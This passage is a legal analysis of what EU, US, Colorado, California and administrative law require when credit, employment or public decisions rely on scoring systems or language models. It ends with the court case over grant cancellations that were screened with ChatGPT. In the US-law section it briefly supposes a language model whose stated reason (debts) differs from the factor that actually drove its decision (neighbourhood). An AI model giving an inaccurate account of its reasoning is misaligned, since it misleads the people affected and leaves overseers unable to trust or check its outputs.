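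In April 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score that replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, so that people can calculate their own scores. The Wiesbaden court took this into account when it rejected the company's claim to secrecy, PPC Land reports.

### Two letters to the refused customer

The rulings give a fair idea of what D&B could have written to CK. The following letter would fail:

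> We assessed your credit standing using a recognised statistical method. The method uses data such as your age, address and payment history, and weights them equally. Each can have a positive, negative or neutral effect. We cannot provide further details because our method is a trade secret. The phone company alone decided whether to offer you a contract.

Most of this comes from what the two Austrian agencies wrote or argued. CK would not learn which facts about her counted, whether they helped or hurt her, or what would have changed the result. D&B could not rely on secrecy without submitting the secret to the authority or a court, and after *SCHUFA* it could not deny that the decision was its own if the phone company drew strongly on the score.

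The next letter would probably meet the ruling. Its facts and figures are invented, since the judgment does not reveal why CK scored badly.

> On 3 May we gave the phone company a score of 33 for you. It automatically refuses anyone who scores below 50. Every score starts at 60. You lost 25 points because our records show an unpaid bill of €140, and 10 points because you have moved house three times in two years. You gained 8 points because you have kept the same bank account for six years. The phone company would have accepted you without the unpaid bill, because you would have scored 58, but without the moves you would have scored 43, which is still too low. We count unpaid bills and frequent moves because people with either have missed payments more often. We told you earlier that your credit standing was very good. That result came from a different calculation, which gave all your data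 equal weight and which the phone company did not use. If the bill is not yours, or if you disagree with the score for another reason, you can write to us and a member of staff will review it.

If an authority accepted that the point values were secret, D&B could omit them and keep the second paragraph, so CK would still learn what the refusal depended on. The third paragraph accounts for the contradiction, as the CJEU required D&B to do. CK could redo the arithmetic, but she could not tell whether D&B had really scored her this way, because a letter with made-up reasons would look just as convincing.

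### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In CK's case, the phone company would have to tell her that it refuses applicants below a fixed score, that no employee looked at her application, and that the score was the only reason for the refusal.

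Article 86 adds most to the GDPR when a human took part in the decision. If a bank officer refuses a loan after reading a language model's summary of the file, the GDPR may not require any explanation. Under Article 86, the bank would have to explain that the model summarised the file and whether the officer looked at anything else. It would also have to give her reasons for refusing, such as a fall in the applicant's income, which even a complete account of how the model works would not include.

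Article 86 requires less in another respect, since it does not mention the logic of the system. A bank might give "income too low for the debt" as the main element and argue that it need not explain how the model reached that result. Recital 171 of the Act weakens this argument because it provides that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The CJEU gave the same justification for the right to an explanation under the GDPR. A court would therefore have good grounds to ask for the reasons behind an output if the output determined the decision.

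Two courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. In one case, a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic calculation of fees fell under the article (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In the other, according to EU Law Radar, the court asks whether it satisfies the right to an explanation if an expert has used professional skill and experience to verify the system's result. That should not be enough, because the person would learn only that an expert agreed with the result. The CJEU may not reach this question, however. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argues that neither case can succeed under Article 86 yet.

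Borrowers also have a right to an explanation under Article 18 of the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. A bank that buys credit scores from an agency therefore cannot simply refer the consumer to that agency.

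### When the deployer does not know the procedure

D&B, SCHUFA and KSV1870 all had a method that someone could look up. The CJEU told controllers to describe their methods simply and truthfully, which assumes that they know them. Suppose the phone company gives CK's file to a frontier model, with written instructions to refuse customers who are unlikely to pay, and the model refuses her. The company knows the file, the instructions and the answer, but it does not know how the model reached that answer, and the developer cannot fully explain this either.

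Ignorance is unlikely to excuse the company. The CJEU ruled that complexity is no excuse, and the Datenschutzbehörde ordered the energy supplier to explain a calculation it had not made, though the supplier could ask the agency that had made it. The trade-secret procedure would not help much either. Data protection authorities can demand information from a controller and from any company that processes data on its behalf, which may include the model's developer, but obtaining the model's billions of parameters would not give them an explanation.

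The answer then depends on what "actually applied" means for such a model. Taking it to mean the instructions fits the ruling badly, though the phone company would prefer that reading because it can easily quote them. D&B could also describe its method, equal weighting, but the Court wanted to know how the profile behind the refusal had come about. A language model may also respond to information its instructions don't mention, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they changed only the data about an applicant's neighbourhood.

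"Actually applied" could instead refer to the computation inside the model. The Court wants CK to receive an accurate summary of what happened, rather than the computation itself. On this reading, someone would have to understand the computation well enough to summarise it, so the company would need interpretability methods that produce a short, true account of a single decision.

The words could instead refer to how the decision depended on CK's data. The company could delete the unpaid bill from her file, run the model again and report whether the result was still a refusal. LG Bayreuth ordered almost exactly this for a scoring system, and paragraph 62 supports the same reading. A court would probably accept this kind of explanation for a language model too, because it gives CK information she can use and the company can produce it without examining the model's internal workings.

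This test would be harder to do well for a file of letters and statements than for a credit score. The company must still have access to the same version of the model, and if the answers vary between runs, it must repeat the test and report how often the result changed. It must also decide what to delete. LG Bayreuth could order a result for every item because the agency had a list of items. The file has no such list, and CK's neighbourhood might show in her address, her bank branch and the name of her child's school. If the company tests only the unpaid bill, it can truthfully report that the bill mattered without ever discovering that the neighbourhood mattered too.

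The requirement to explain "principles" is also harder to meet with a general-purpose model. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must explain why the kinds of data it used help to predict creditworthiness, which a credit agency can do from its repayment records. A general-purpose model is trained mostly on text and has not been fitted to the phone company's past customers. The company could show that the model refused CK because she had moved house three times, but it might have no evidence that people who move often are less likely to pay their phone bills.

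## What United States law requires an explanation to contain

American credit law requires a shorter explanation than the EU's Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, often just a few phrases. But the phrases must be accurate, and the rules are fairly detailed about which ones are acceptable. If a United States lender refused CK a loan because she had moved house three times, for example, it would have to tell her that the moves were a reason, but it would not have to show that people who move often are less likely to pay.

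### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to specific reasons when a lender denies her credit. The lender must send her an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It must also send a notice when it closes an account, worsens the terms of an existing account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

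Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's notice of refusal to give the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that contributed most to the refusal. The lender cannot merely say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

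Regulation B includes sample forms with common reasons to tick, such as length of employment. If the real reason is not on the form, the lender must add it rather than tick the closest item. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a finance company that had told a car buyer only that his credit references were insufficient. The phrase came from the sample list and did not tell him what was wrong with his references.

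The same rule would apply to the nine standard codes in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A real lender that refused someone because of her neighbourhood and sent her one of those codes would break the rule, even if the code was the best available.

A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address too briefly. LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, required far more when it ordered a credit agency to state what each score would have been without each item.

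The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a separate duty when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It must list a fifth if one of the key factors is the number of recent inquiries, which are records of companies looking at the applicant's credit file.

The key factors explain an applicant's credit score, but the lender may have refused her for another reason. Suppose high card balances lowered a woman's score, but the bank refused her because the repayments would take half her income, which does not appear in her credit report. The bank must send her both the key factors and its own reason, because under the commentary the key factors alone do not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

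### Choosing the principal reasons

A points table shows how many points an applicant got for each factor, but not which factors contributed most to the refusal. The commentary sets no limit on the number of reasons a lender can give, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that scores twenty factors therefore has to choose which ones to report.

The commentary describes two ways for a lender to choose the principal reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The lender can use the average for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants.

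Suppose the pass mark is 120 and an applicant scores 90. "Credit use" means how much of her available credit she has borrowed.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Credit use | 25 | 40 | 15 | 38 | 13 |
| Employment | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
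| Total | 90 | 122 | 32 | 138 | 48 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method produces credit use and recent inquiries. The second produces payment history and credit use, and puts recent inquiries last. Both answers are defensible because the commentary allows both methods and the bank scored all these factors. The principal reason therefore depends on which method the bank chose, and the bank does not have to tell her that it made a choice.

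In this case the second letter would help her more, although the first, which compares her with people who narrowly passed, sounds more useful for passing next time. If she raised her points for credit use and inquiries to that group's averages, she would have only 112 points in total, and the bank would refuse her again. If she instead raised her points for payment history and credit use to the averages for all applicants, she would have 123 and get the loan. Neither letter would tell her how many points she needs, because a lender must give her the reasons for the refusal but doesn't have to tell her how to get approved.

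A lender may use another method if it produces results substantially similar to those of either of these two. It would probably struggle to defend switching methods between applicants to avoid giving an awkward reason. The reasons can also change unintentionally. If the bank begins to attract people with worse payment histories, the average for all applicants falls, and someone with the same points as this woman may be given different reasons.

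Both methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In an ensemble of decision trees, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so lenders instead compute attributions, which estimate how much each factor contributed to the score, and rank those. They still have to choose a comparison group. A language model that reads a file of letters and statements has no list of factors to average.

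Regulation B distinguishes credit scoring systems, which lenders derive statistically from the records of good and bad borrowers, from "judgmental" systems, which include every other method. A general-purpose language model that nobody has fitted to such records would seem to be a judgmental system, as a loan officer's assessment is. The commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental decision to relate to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed.

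That wording is hard to apply to a model, which processes every word in the file. If "reviewed" meant "processed", the bank could give any unfavourable fact in the file as its reason. A court would more likely require the bank to give the facts that affected the model's answer, because the notice must still state the principal reasons. The bank would then have to identify those facts.

### The withdrawn circulars

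The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), that a lender still owes specific reasons if its algorithm is too complex to reveal them. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and it may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

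In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Lenders must therefore be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

In circular 2023-03, the bureau warned lenders against relying on the sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, telling her that her projected income was insufficient would probably not be enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

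The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. But the circulars interpreted duties that already existed. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to be accurate. Neither makes an exception for complex models, so a bank would still have a weak case if it argued in court that its model was too complicated to explain.

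The withdrawal matters more for the footnote, because Regulation B does not mention post-hoc explanations. A lender could now argue that it may rely on a popular approximation method without testing it. An applicant could reply that the lender must give accurate reasons, and that using a popular method does not make the reasons accurate. Her argument seems better, but she can no longer cite the bureau's guidance for it.

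Applicants can sue under the Act, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Showing that the stated reasons are inaccurate also usually requires running the model many times, which a bank supervisor is in a much better position to demand than an applicant.

### Stated reasons after the effects test

In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B to end the effects test. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral criterion that excluded one racial group more than others, even unintentionally. The lender could defend the criterion by showing that it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. An applicant must now show intentional discrimination.

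This makes a truthful reason less useful to someone looking for unlawful grounds. Suppose a bank sends many applicants letters explaining that it refused them because they move house often. A lawyer could once have used those letters to identify the criterion and ask whether it excluded more Black applicants than white ones. Now the lawyer could still lose after proving that it did and that the bank had a fairer alternative. Lawyers can still use the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers unintended effects.

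False reasons may have become more important as evidence of intentional discrimination. People who allege it rarely have a confession, so they often try to show that the stated reason was a pretext. This works less well when a language model supplied the reason. If the model rejected an applicant because of her neighbourhood but its explanation cited her debts, the bank's letter to her is false, but it is possible that nobody at the bank lied or even knew it was false.

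The bank would still have violated Regulation B by sending an inaccurate notice, because the duty to give accurate reasons applies whether or not the bank intended to discriminate. It could therefore be liable for the notice even if the refusal was lawful under the Act. This gives the bank some reason to find out which factors determine its model's decisions.

Regulation B has an exception for inadvertent errors in notices, which covers mechanical, electronic and clerical mistakes, but only if the lender maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. The bank might argue that the model's false reason was an electronic error. It could hardly show that it had such procedures if it never tested the model's reasons, so it may need to validate those reasons even without the 2022 footnote.

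### Colorado's statute and draft rules

Outside credit, most people in the United States who are turned down by an automated system have no comparable right to reasons. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 extends notices to employment, housing and several other fields but contains little about reasons. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. It must also tell them how to request further details, such as the system's name, version and developer and the sources of their data.

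Under this wording, a landlord could perhaps write, "We refused your application. Our manager considered a score from an automated system." That describes the decision and the system's role but gives no reason for the refusal.

Colorado's earlier AI law, passed in 2024, required deployers to disclose the principal reasons for a decision. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with one that omits the requirement. The attorney general's Department of Law then proposed to restore the requirement in Rule 6.4(B) of its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed in August 2026.

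Under the draft, a deployer must state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. "Internal standards or policies" would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. The deployer must also disclose any factor that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. If it refused someone because information was missing, it must say what information it needs to make a decision.

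The draft goes further than Regulation B on inferences, which are conclusions that a deployer or its system draws from a person's data. If an inference was a principal reason for a decision, the deployer must identify it and the data behind it. In one of the department's examples, an employer that rejects someone because of her socioeconomic status, which it inferred from her employment history and location, must tell her so. In another, a landlord who doubles a tenant's security deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage must give the tenant the risk score, 82 out of 100, and say that it was based on rental history and credit score.

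This rule suits language models, which often draw conclusions that appear nowhere in the file. If a model's written assessment describes an applicant as unlikely to stay long, the employer can disclose that inference. But the model may also have inferred something it never wrote down, such as the applicant's age, which the employer would not find by reading the assessment.

Under Rule 6.4(B)(11) and (12), a deployer breaks the rules if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the decision. These provisions are close to the CFPB's withdrawn position on credit, but they would apply to employers, landlords and insurers.

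*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. That follows from the draft rules, but almost any vendor can produce a list of plausible reasons, so the practical effect depends on how much proof of accuracy the attorney general demands.

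The department's examples also set a low standard. In one, an employer refuses to promote a software developer, citing her "performance evaluation scores for the past 6 years" and her technical assessment score. She would not learn which score was too low or what score she needed.

*Making review rights usable*, Contestability's public comment on the rules, illustrates the problem by describing a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". The actual reason for the decision was that her records showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve. If she knew that, she could check whether the records had missed a job or the employer had misapplied its criterion.

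### Whether Colorado can require reasons

Opponents could challenge the department's authority to require principal reasons at all. The earlier law contained that requirement, and the legislature dropped it. The new statute lists subjects that the attorney general's rules may cover, including types of data, the system's role and overlap with other laws, but does not mention reasons.

The department can reasonably answer that the list is not exhaustive and that the legislature wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. It can add that human reviewers must be able to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, so the legislature expected deployers to be able to obtain those factors, at least when they offer a review. But the legislature removed the duty to disclose reasons, which would give a challenger a serious argument.

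Colorado's draft leaves lenders mostly under the federal standard. If a bank refuses a loan and sends the federal credit notice within 30 days of the decision, it only has to add the information Colorado requires about the system and the applicant's rights. It does not have to identify inferences separately.

The draft treats employers that send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in the same way, which seems to let them avoid giving principal reasons by using background reports. In the department's example, an employer uses a system and information from consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. It sends federal notices to the other 77 and owes them no separate Colorado disclosure if it adds the information about the system and their rights. But a federal notice based on a background report identifies the agency that supplied the report and includes instructions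 for disputing it. It need not include the employer's reasons for rejecting the applicant.

The department issued a revised and renumbered draft on 6 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected at a hearing on 26 October to the draft's short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws.

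The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that would not bind it later. The complaint is fair because employers cannot easily replace a tool between publication and 1 January.

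Crenshaw also objected that deployers would have to name each source of personal data, including their vendors' sources. The Chamber would let them name only categories, such as public records. That would be easier for a company with many vendors but would make errors much harder to correct, because a person needs to know which data broker holds the wrong record. The statute also lists "sources" separately from "categories", which suggests that the legislature wanted both.

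The revised draft would require a deployer to give a person her score or ranking if she asked for her data. The Chamber also objects to this requirement because it fears that outsiders could use disclosed scores to reconstruct a model. One applicant's score reveals very little about a model, so this risk seems real only if someone collects many scores along with the data behind them.

Consumer groups want stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposals a positive step but argued that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

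The department appears not to have adopted final rules by late November 2026, so the requirements of the August draft could still change.

### California's right to ask

California's rules rely more on people asking for an explanation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business must describe the system before using it, including the categories of personal information that affect its output. After a decision, a person can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

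The answer must include both the output and the "parameters" that generated it. For a points table, these could be the factors and their points. A language model has billions of parameters, which would be useless to the person who asked. The rules require a plain-language explanation, so a business would do better to describe the facts that affected the result. But the rules do not use Regulation B's standard of principal reasons, so a business might try to satisfy them with a general account of how it instructed the model.

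### Developers and companies that build on their models

A deployer often depends on its vendor for these explanations. Colorado therefore requires developers that supply systems for consequential decisions to document each system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Developers must also tell deployers if they withhold information that deployers need for their notices.

The statute partly addresses models that change after a decision. Developers must notify deployers of material updates, and both must keep compliance records, which can include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years. An auditor could then learn which version rejected an applicant. But the statute does not expressly require anyone to keep a working copy of that version, so the auditor may be unable to test it.

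Under the August draft, a developer's instructions "should" cover, where appropriate, how to determine the "reasoning and primary factors" behind a particular output. The rules are stricter for deployers, which violate them if they cannot explain the principal reasons. A developer can withhold trade secrets, but it must cite its legal authority and still provide, in another form, enough information to meet its duties.

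Many products involve three companies. For example, a software company might use another firm's language model to build a tool for screening job applicants, and sell the tool to employers. The draft calls the software company a "midstream developer". It must make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation that the model's developer created under the statute, and pass it on to the employers.

Such documentation may not exist, because the statute does not require it from a developer that did not supply its model for consequential decisions. The statute also does not treat a company as a developer if someone built the company's component into a decision system without the company's actual knowledge. It excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody intends or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. In these cases, the software company could document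 its own instructions and tests, but it might know little about how the model was trained or why it produces a particular answer.

The employer would still be responsible for the explanation. The statute excuses a deployer from giving the system's version or data sources if the developer did not supply that information, but the deployer must still describe the decision and the system's role in it. The August draft treats the principal reasons as part of that description. An employer whose vendor cannot help would therefore have to do its own testing, for example by changing facts in an applicant's file and running the tool again. If the employer could not establish the principal reasons that way, it could not lawfully rely on the tool to reject people under the draft.

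## What public authorities must give as reasons

An American lender may refuse a loan because the applicant's car is too old, as long as it gives her that reason. Public authorities have less freedom, because they may use their powers only on grounds that the law allows. Suppose a statute requires a council to allocate social housing by need, and the council turns a woman down because a model predicts that she will fall behind with the rent. Giving her that reason would be accurate, but it would show that the refusal was unlawful.

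A public authority's reasons therefore have to justify the decision as well as explain it. If the woman goes to court, the judge will read the council's reasons to see whether it applied the right test, considered what it had to and reached a conclusion that the evidence supports. The judge will not normally decide afresh whether she should get a home.

### When authorities owe reasons, and how good they must be

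English law has no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but fairness often requires them. The leading case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), decided by the House of Lords. Four men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary had fixed the minimum period each would serve for retribution and deterrence, after taking judges' advice, which he was free to reject. The men knew roughly how long their periods were, but he refused to tell them how he had decided on the lengths.

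Lord Mustill, who gave the main opinion, concluded that this was unfair. The length of the sentence was the most important thing in a prisoner's life, and he was told it without any explanation: "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." The men could also ask a court to review the decision, but without reasons they had almost no way to tell whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct.

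The Home Secretary argued that a prisoner already knew the facts of his crime and could work out the reasons from them. Lord Mustill replied that the prisoner did not know what the Home Secretary had made of those facts. The same objection would apply to a council that showed a housing applicant all the data in her file but did not explain how a model had used them.

Under *Doody*, fairness also often requires the authority to tell people the gist of what counts against them before it decides, because they usually cannot argue their case well without knowing this. A council might therefore have to show the woman an adverse prediction before relying on it, whereas a lender sends an adverse action notice only after the refusal.

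The House of Lords set out what makes reasons adequate in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), a planning case. The reasons must be intelligible and let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". Estates Gazette explains that a person challenging a decision must also show that the inadequate reasons substantially prejudiced her before a court will overturn it.

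Under this test, the reasons an authority must give depend partly on what the person argued. If the housing applicant wrote that the council's own mistake caused her old rent arrears, and the point was important to her case, the council must say whether it accepted that. A ranked list of the factors behind her score could accurately include "rent arrears" and still be inadequate, because it would not show whether the council accepted her explanation.

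EU law imposes a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons for them, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration. Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, but national authorities have a similar duty, as a general principle, when they apply EU law. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority must normally send its reasons with the decision. It cannot make up for missing reasons by providing them once the case is in court.

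Canada's Supreme Court held in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019) that reasons must be justified, transparent and intelligible, and that when a decision affects someone severely, the reasons must "reflect the stakes". An official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto because his parents turned out to be Russian spies, and the Court found that she had not justified her reading of the citizenship statute. An authority that ends a disabled man's only income therefore owes him fuller reasons than one that refuses him a parking permit, whichever model it used. Under Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, the explanation required also depends on the decision's impact.

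### The grounds given at the time

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a rule that would have required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency doubted that the belts would do much good, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice.

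An older rule, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), bears more directly on automated decisions. The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that would give other holders of these shares stock in the new company, but would give the managers only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. It reasoned that court-made rules for trustees prohibited such purchases.

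The Supreme Court found that the courts' rules did not go that far. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a stricter rule. The Court accepted that the Commission might have had the power to adopt such a rule. But it refused to uphold the order on that basis, because the order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the order.

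Courts are more lenient with legislatures and lower courts than with agencies. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that appeal courts can affirm a correct judgment that rests on the wrong reasons. In *Chenery*, the Court treated agencies differently because Congress had given the policy judgment to the Commission alone, so a court that upheld the order on a new policy ground would have been making the policy itself.

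Justice Black, dissenting, thought that the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the ruling would only make it "use more words". As Justice Murphy recounts in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), the Commission did reach the same result after reconsidering the case and recasting its reasoning, and the Court then upheld it. A person who wins on this rule may therefore get only the same refusal with better reasons.

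### Whether a later computation can supply the reason

Suppose a benefits agency stops a man's payments because an ensemble of decision trees puts his risk of fraud above a fixed limit. In its letter, the agency tells him only that he failed a risk check. After he sues, the agency runs an attribution method and finds that his three changes of address raised the score most. It now wants to give the court that reason.

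The agency could argue that the method adds no new ground. In *Chenery*, the lawyers proposed a policy that the Commission had never adopted. Here the model, the man's file and the limit all existed on the day of the decision and together fixed the result, and the attribution only describes how they did so. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to explain their original reasoning more fully later, but not to add new reasons without making a new decision.

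The man could reply that the cause the agency found is not a ground for its decision. *Chenery* protects the judgment of the body Congress chose, and nobody at the agency judged that three changes of address are a good reason to stop someone's benefits. The agency also chose its method after he sued, so it could have tried several and submitted the result easiest to defend.

The man's argument seems stronger if the agency never recorded why the model's inputs were relevant to fraud. The agency would have a much better case if, before using the model, it had explained which inputs it relied on, why they mattered and how it had set the limit, and had chosen its attribution method. The later computation would then only show how a recorded policy applied to one file. An agency with a points table can easily meet this condition because the table is the policy. A language model's instructions also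 record a policy, but the agency would still have to show that the model followed them.

If the program ran the attribution just before sending the letter, the reason would be on time, but that would not be enough, because no official would have considered it. If an official instead read the attribution, checked the file and concluded that the changes of address justified stopping the payments, that conclusion would be the agency's ground. The court could then review it like any other ground, even if the attribution described the model poorly.

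English courts are somewhat more flexible about late reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex p. Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that an authority may sometimes clarify its reasons in evidence. But it refused to let the council give a new reason for turning away a homeless family in place of the one it had stated. An attribution produced after the decision might count as clarification if the original letter had already named the main factors, but would be very unlikely to if the letter gave only a score.

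### Three disputes about algorithms

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores the district used in deciding whom to dismiss. Software from a private company, SAS, calculated each teacher's score from her pupils' progress in standardised tests. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them with the limited access SAS allowed. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change their colleagues' scores.

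The federal court let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. It did not order SAS to reveal the method, reasoning that if a secret algorithm made a fair process impossible, the remedy was to end the policy while keeping the algorithm secret. The court rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The parties later settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

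Verification can prove less about a language model's decision. A teacher with SAS's formula and data could have checked her score against the formula and shown any error. If a district asked a language model to rate her from her personnel file, she could perhaps run the same model again and get the same rating. But this would not show that the rating was correct, because there would be no formula to compare it with.

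In two sets of rulings in 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, asked for more than verification. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some ended up far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and the ministry could not explain why.

In April 2019 the Council of State held that the algorithm was itself an administrative rule, so people had to be able to know it and judges had to be able to review it fully. The ministry had to publish the formula and explain it by translating it into the legal rule behind it. In December the court added that a human must be able to check and correct the result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that companies supplying software used to exercise public power accept that they will have to be transparent.

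An authority could translate the ministry's algorithm this way because someone had written it to carry out rules about rankings and preferences, but it could not do the same for a language model's parameters, which nobody wrote to carry out a statute. France's Constitutional Council reached a related conclusion in 2018, when it barred authorities from deciding solely by algorithms that revise their own rules beyond the authority's control.

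The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more tolerant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report in which COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated him likely to reoffend. The company would not disclose how it weighed his answers. The court upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it. The judge had given other reasons, and Loomis could check the answers that went into the score. The court also required such reports to carry written warnings about the tool's limits.

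In the Houston case, a teacher could be dismissed because of her scores, so she had to be able to test them. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case, the judge had other grounds, which a higher court could review without understanding the score. *Loomis* is therefore attractive to any authority with an opaque model, because the authority only needs an official who can state reasons independent of the score. But an official who has just seen a high risk score may find those reasons more persuasive than she otherwise would, and her written reasons would not reveal this.

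### When officials use a language model to decide

In March 2025 two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, began choosing which grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities to cancel. The federal judge McMahon (2026) describes their method in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The endowment's staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the two men gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that the staff had not linked to DEI and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

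ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. Its explanation summarised the project and ended with "#DEI". The endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written these rationales, objected that some of them showed no link to DEI. The DOGE employees overruled him and in early April cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

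The letters to the scholars gave different reasons. One version cited the agency's "needs and priorities" and the president's agenda. It carried the chairman's name, although DOGE employees had drafted and sent it. A scholar could not have learned from it who made the decision, what criterion they used, or that ChatGPT was involved.

These facts emerged because McMahon insisted on seeing the real grounds for the decision. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them showed how anyone had selected the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the court could not review the decision on that record or accept reasons constructed afterwards. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence about ChatGPT. If other courts follow this ruling, agencies that rely on a language model will have to disclose their prompts and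 the model's answers when someone sues.

In the final judgment of May 2026, McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The judgment does not rest on the duty to give reasons. McMahon also rejected the government's attempt to attribute the classifications to ChatGPT. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the ruling that the classifications were "the Government's own", since DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The endowment has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

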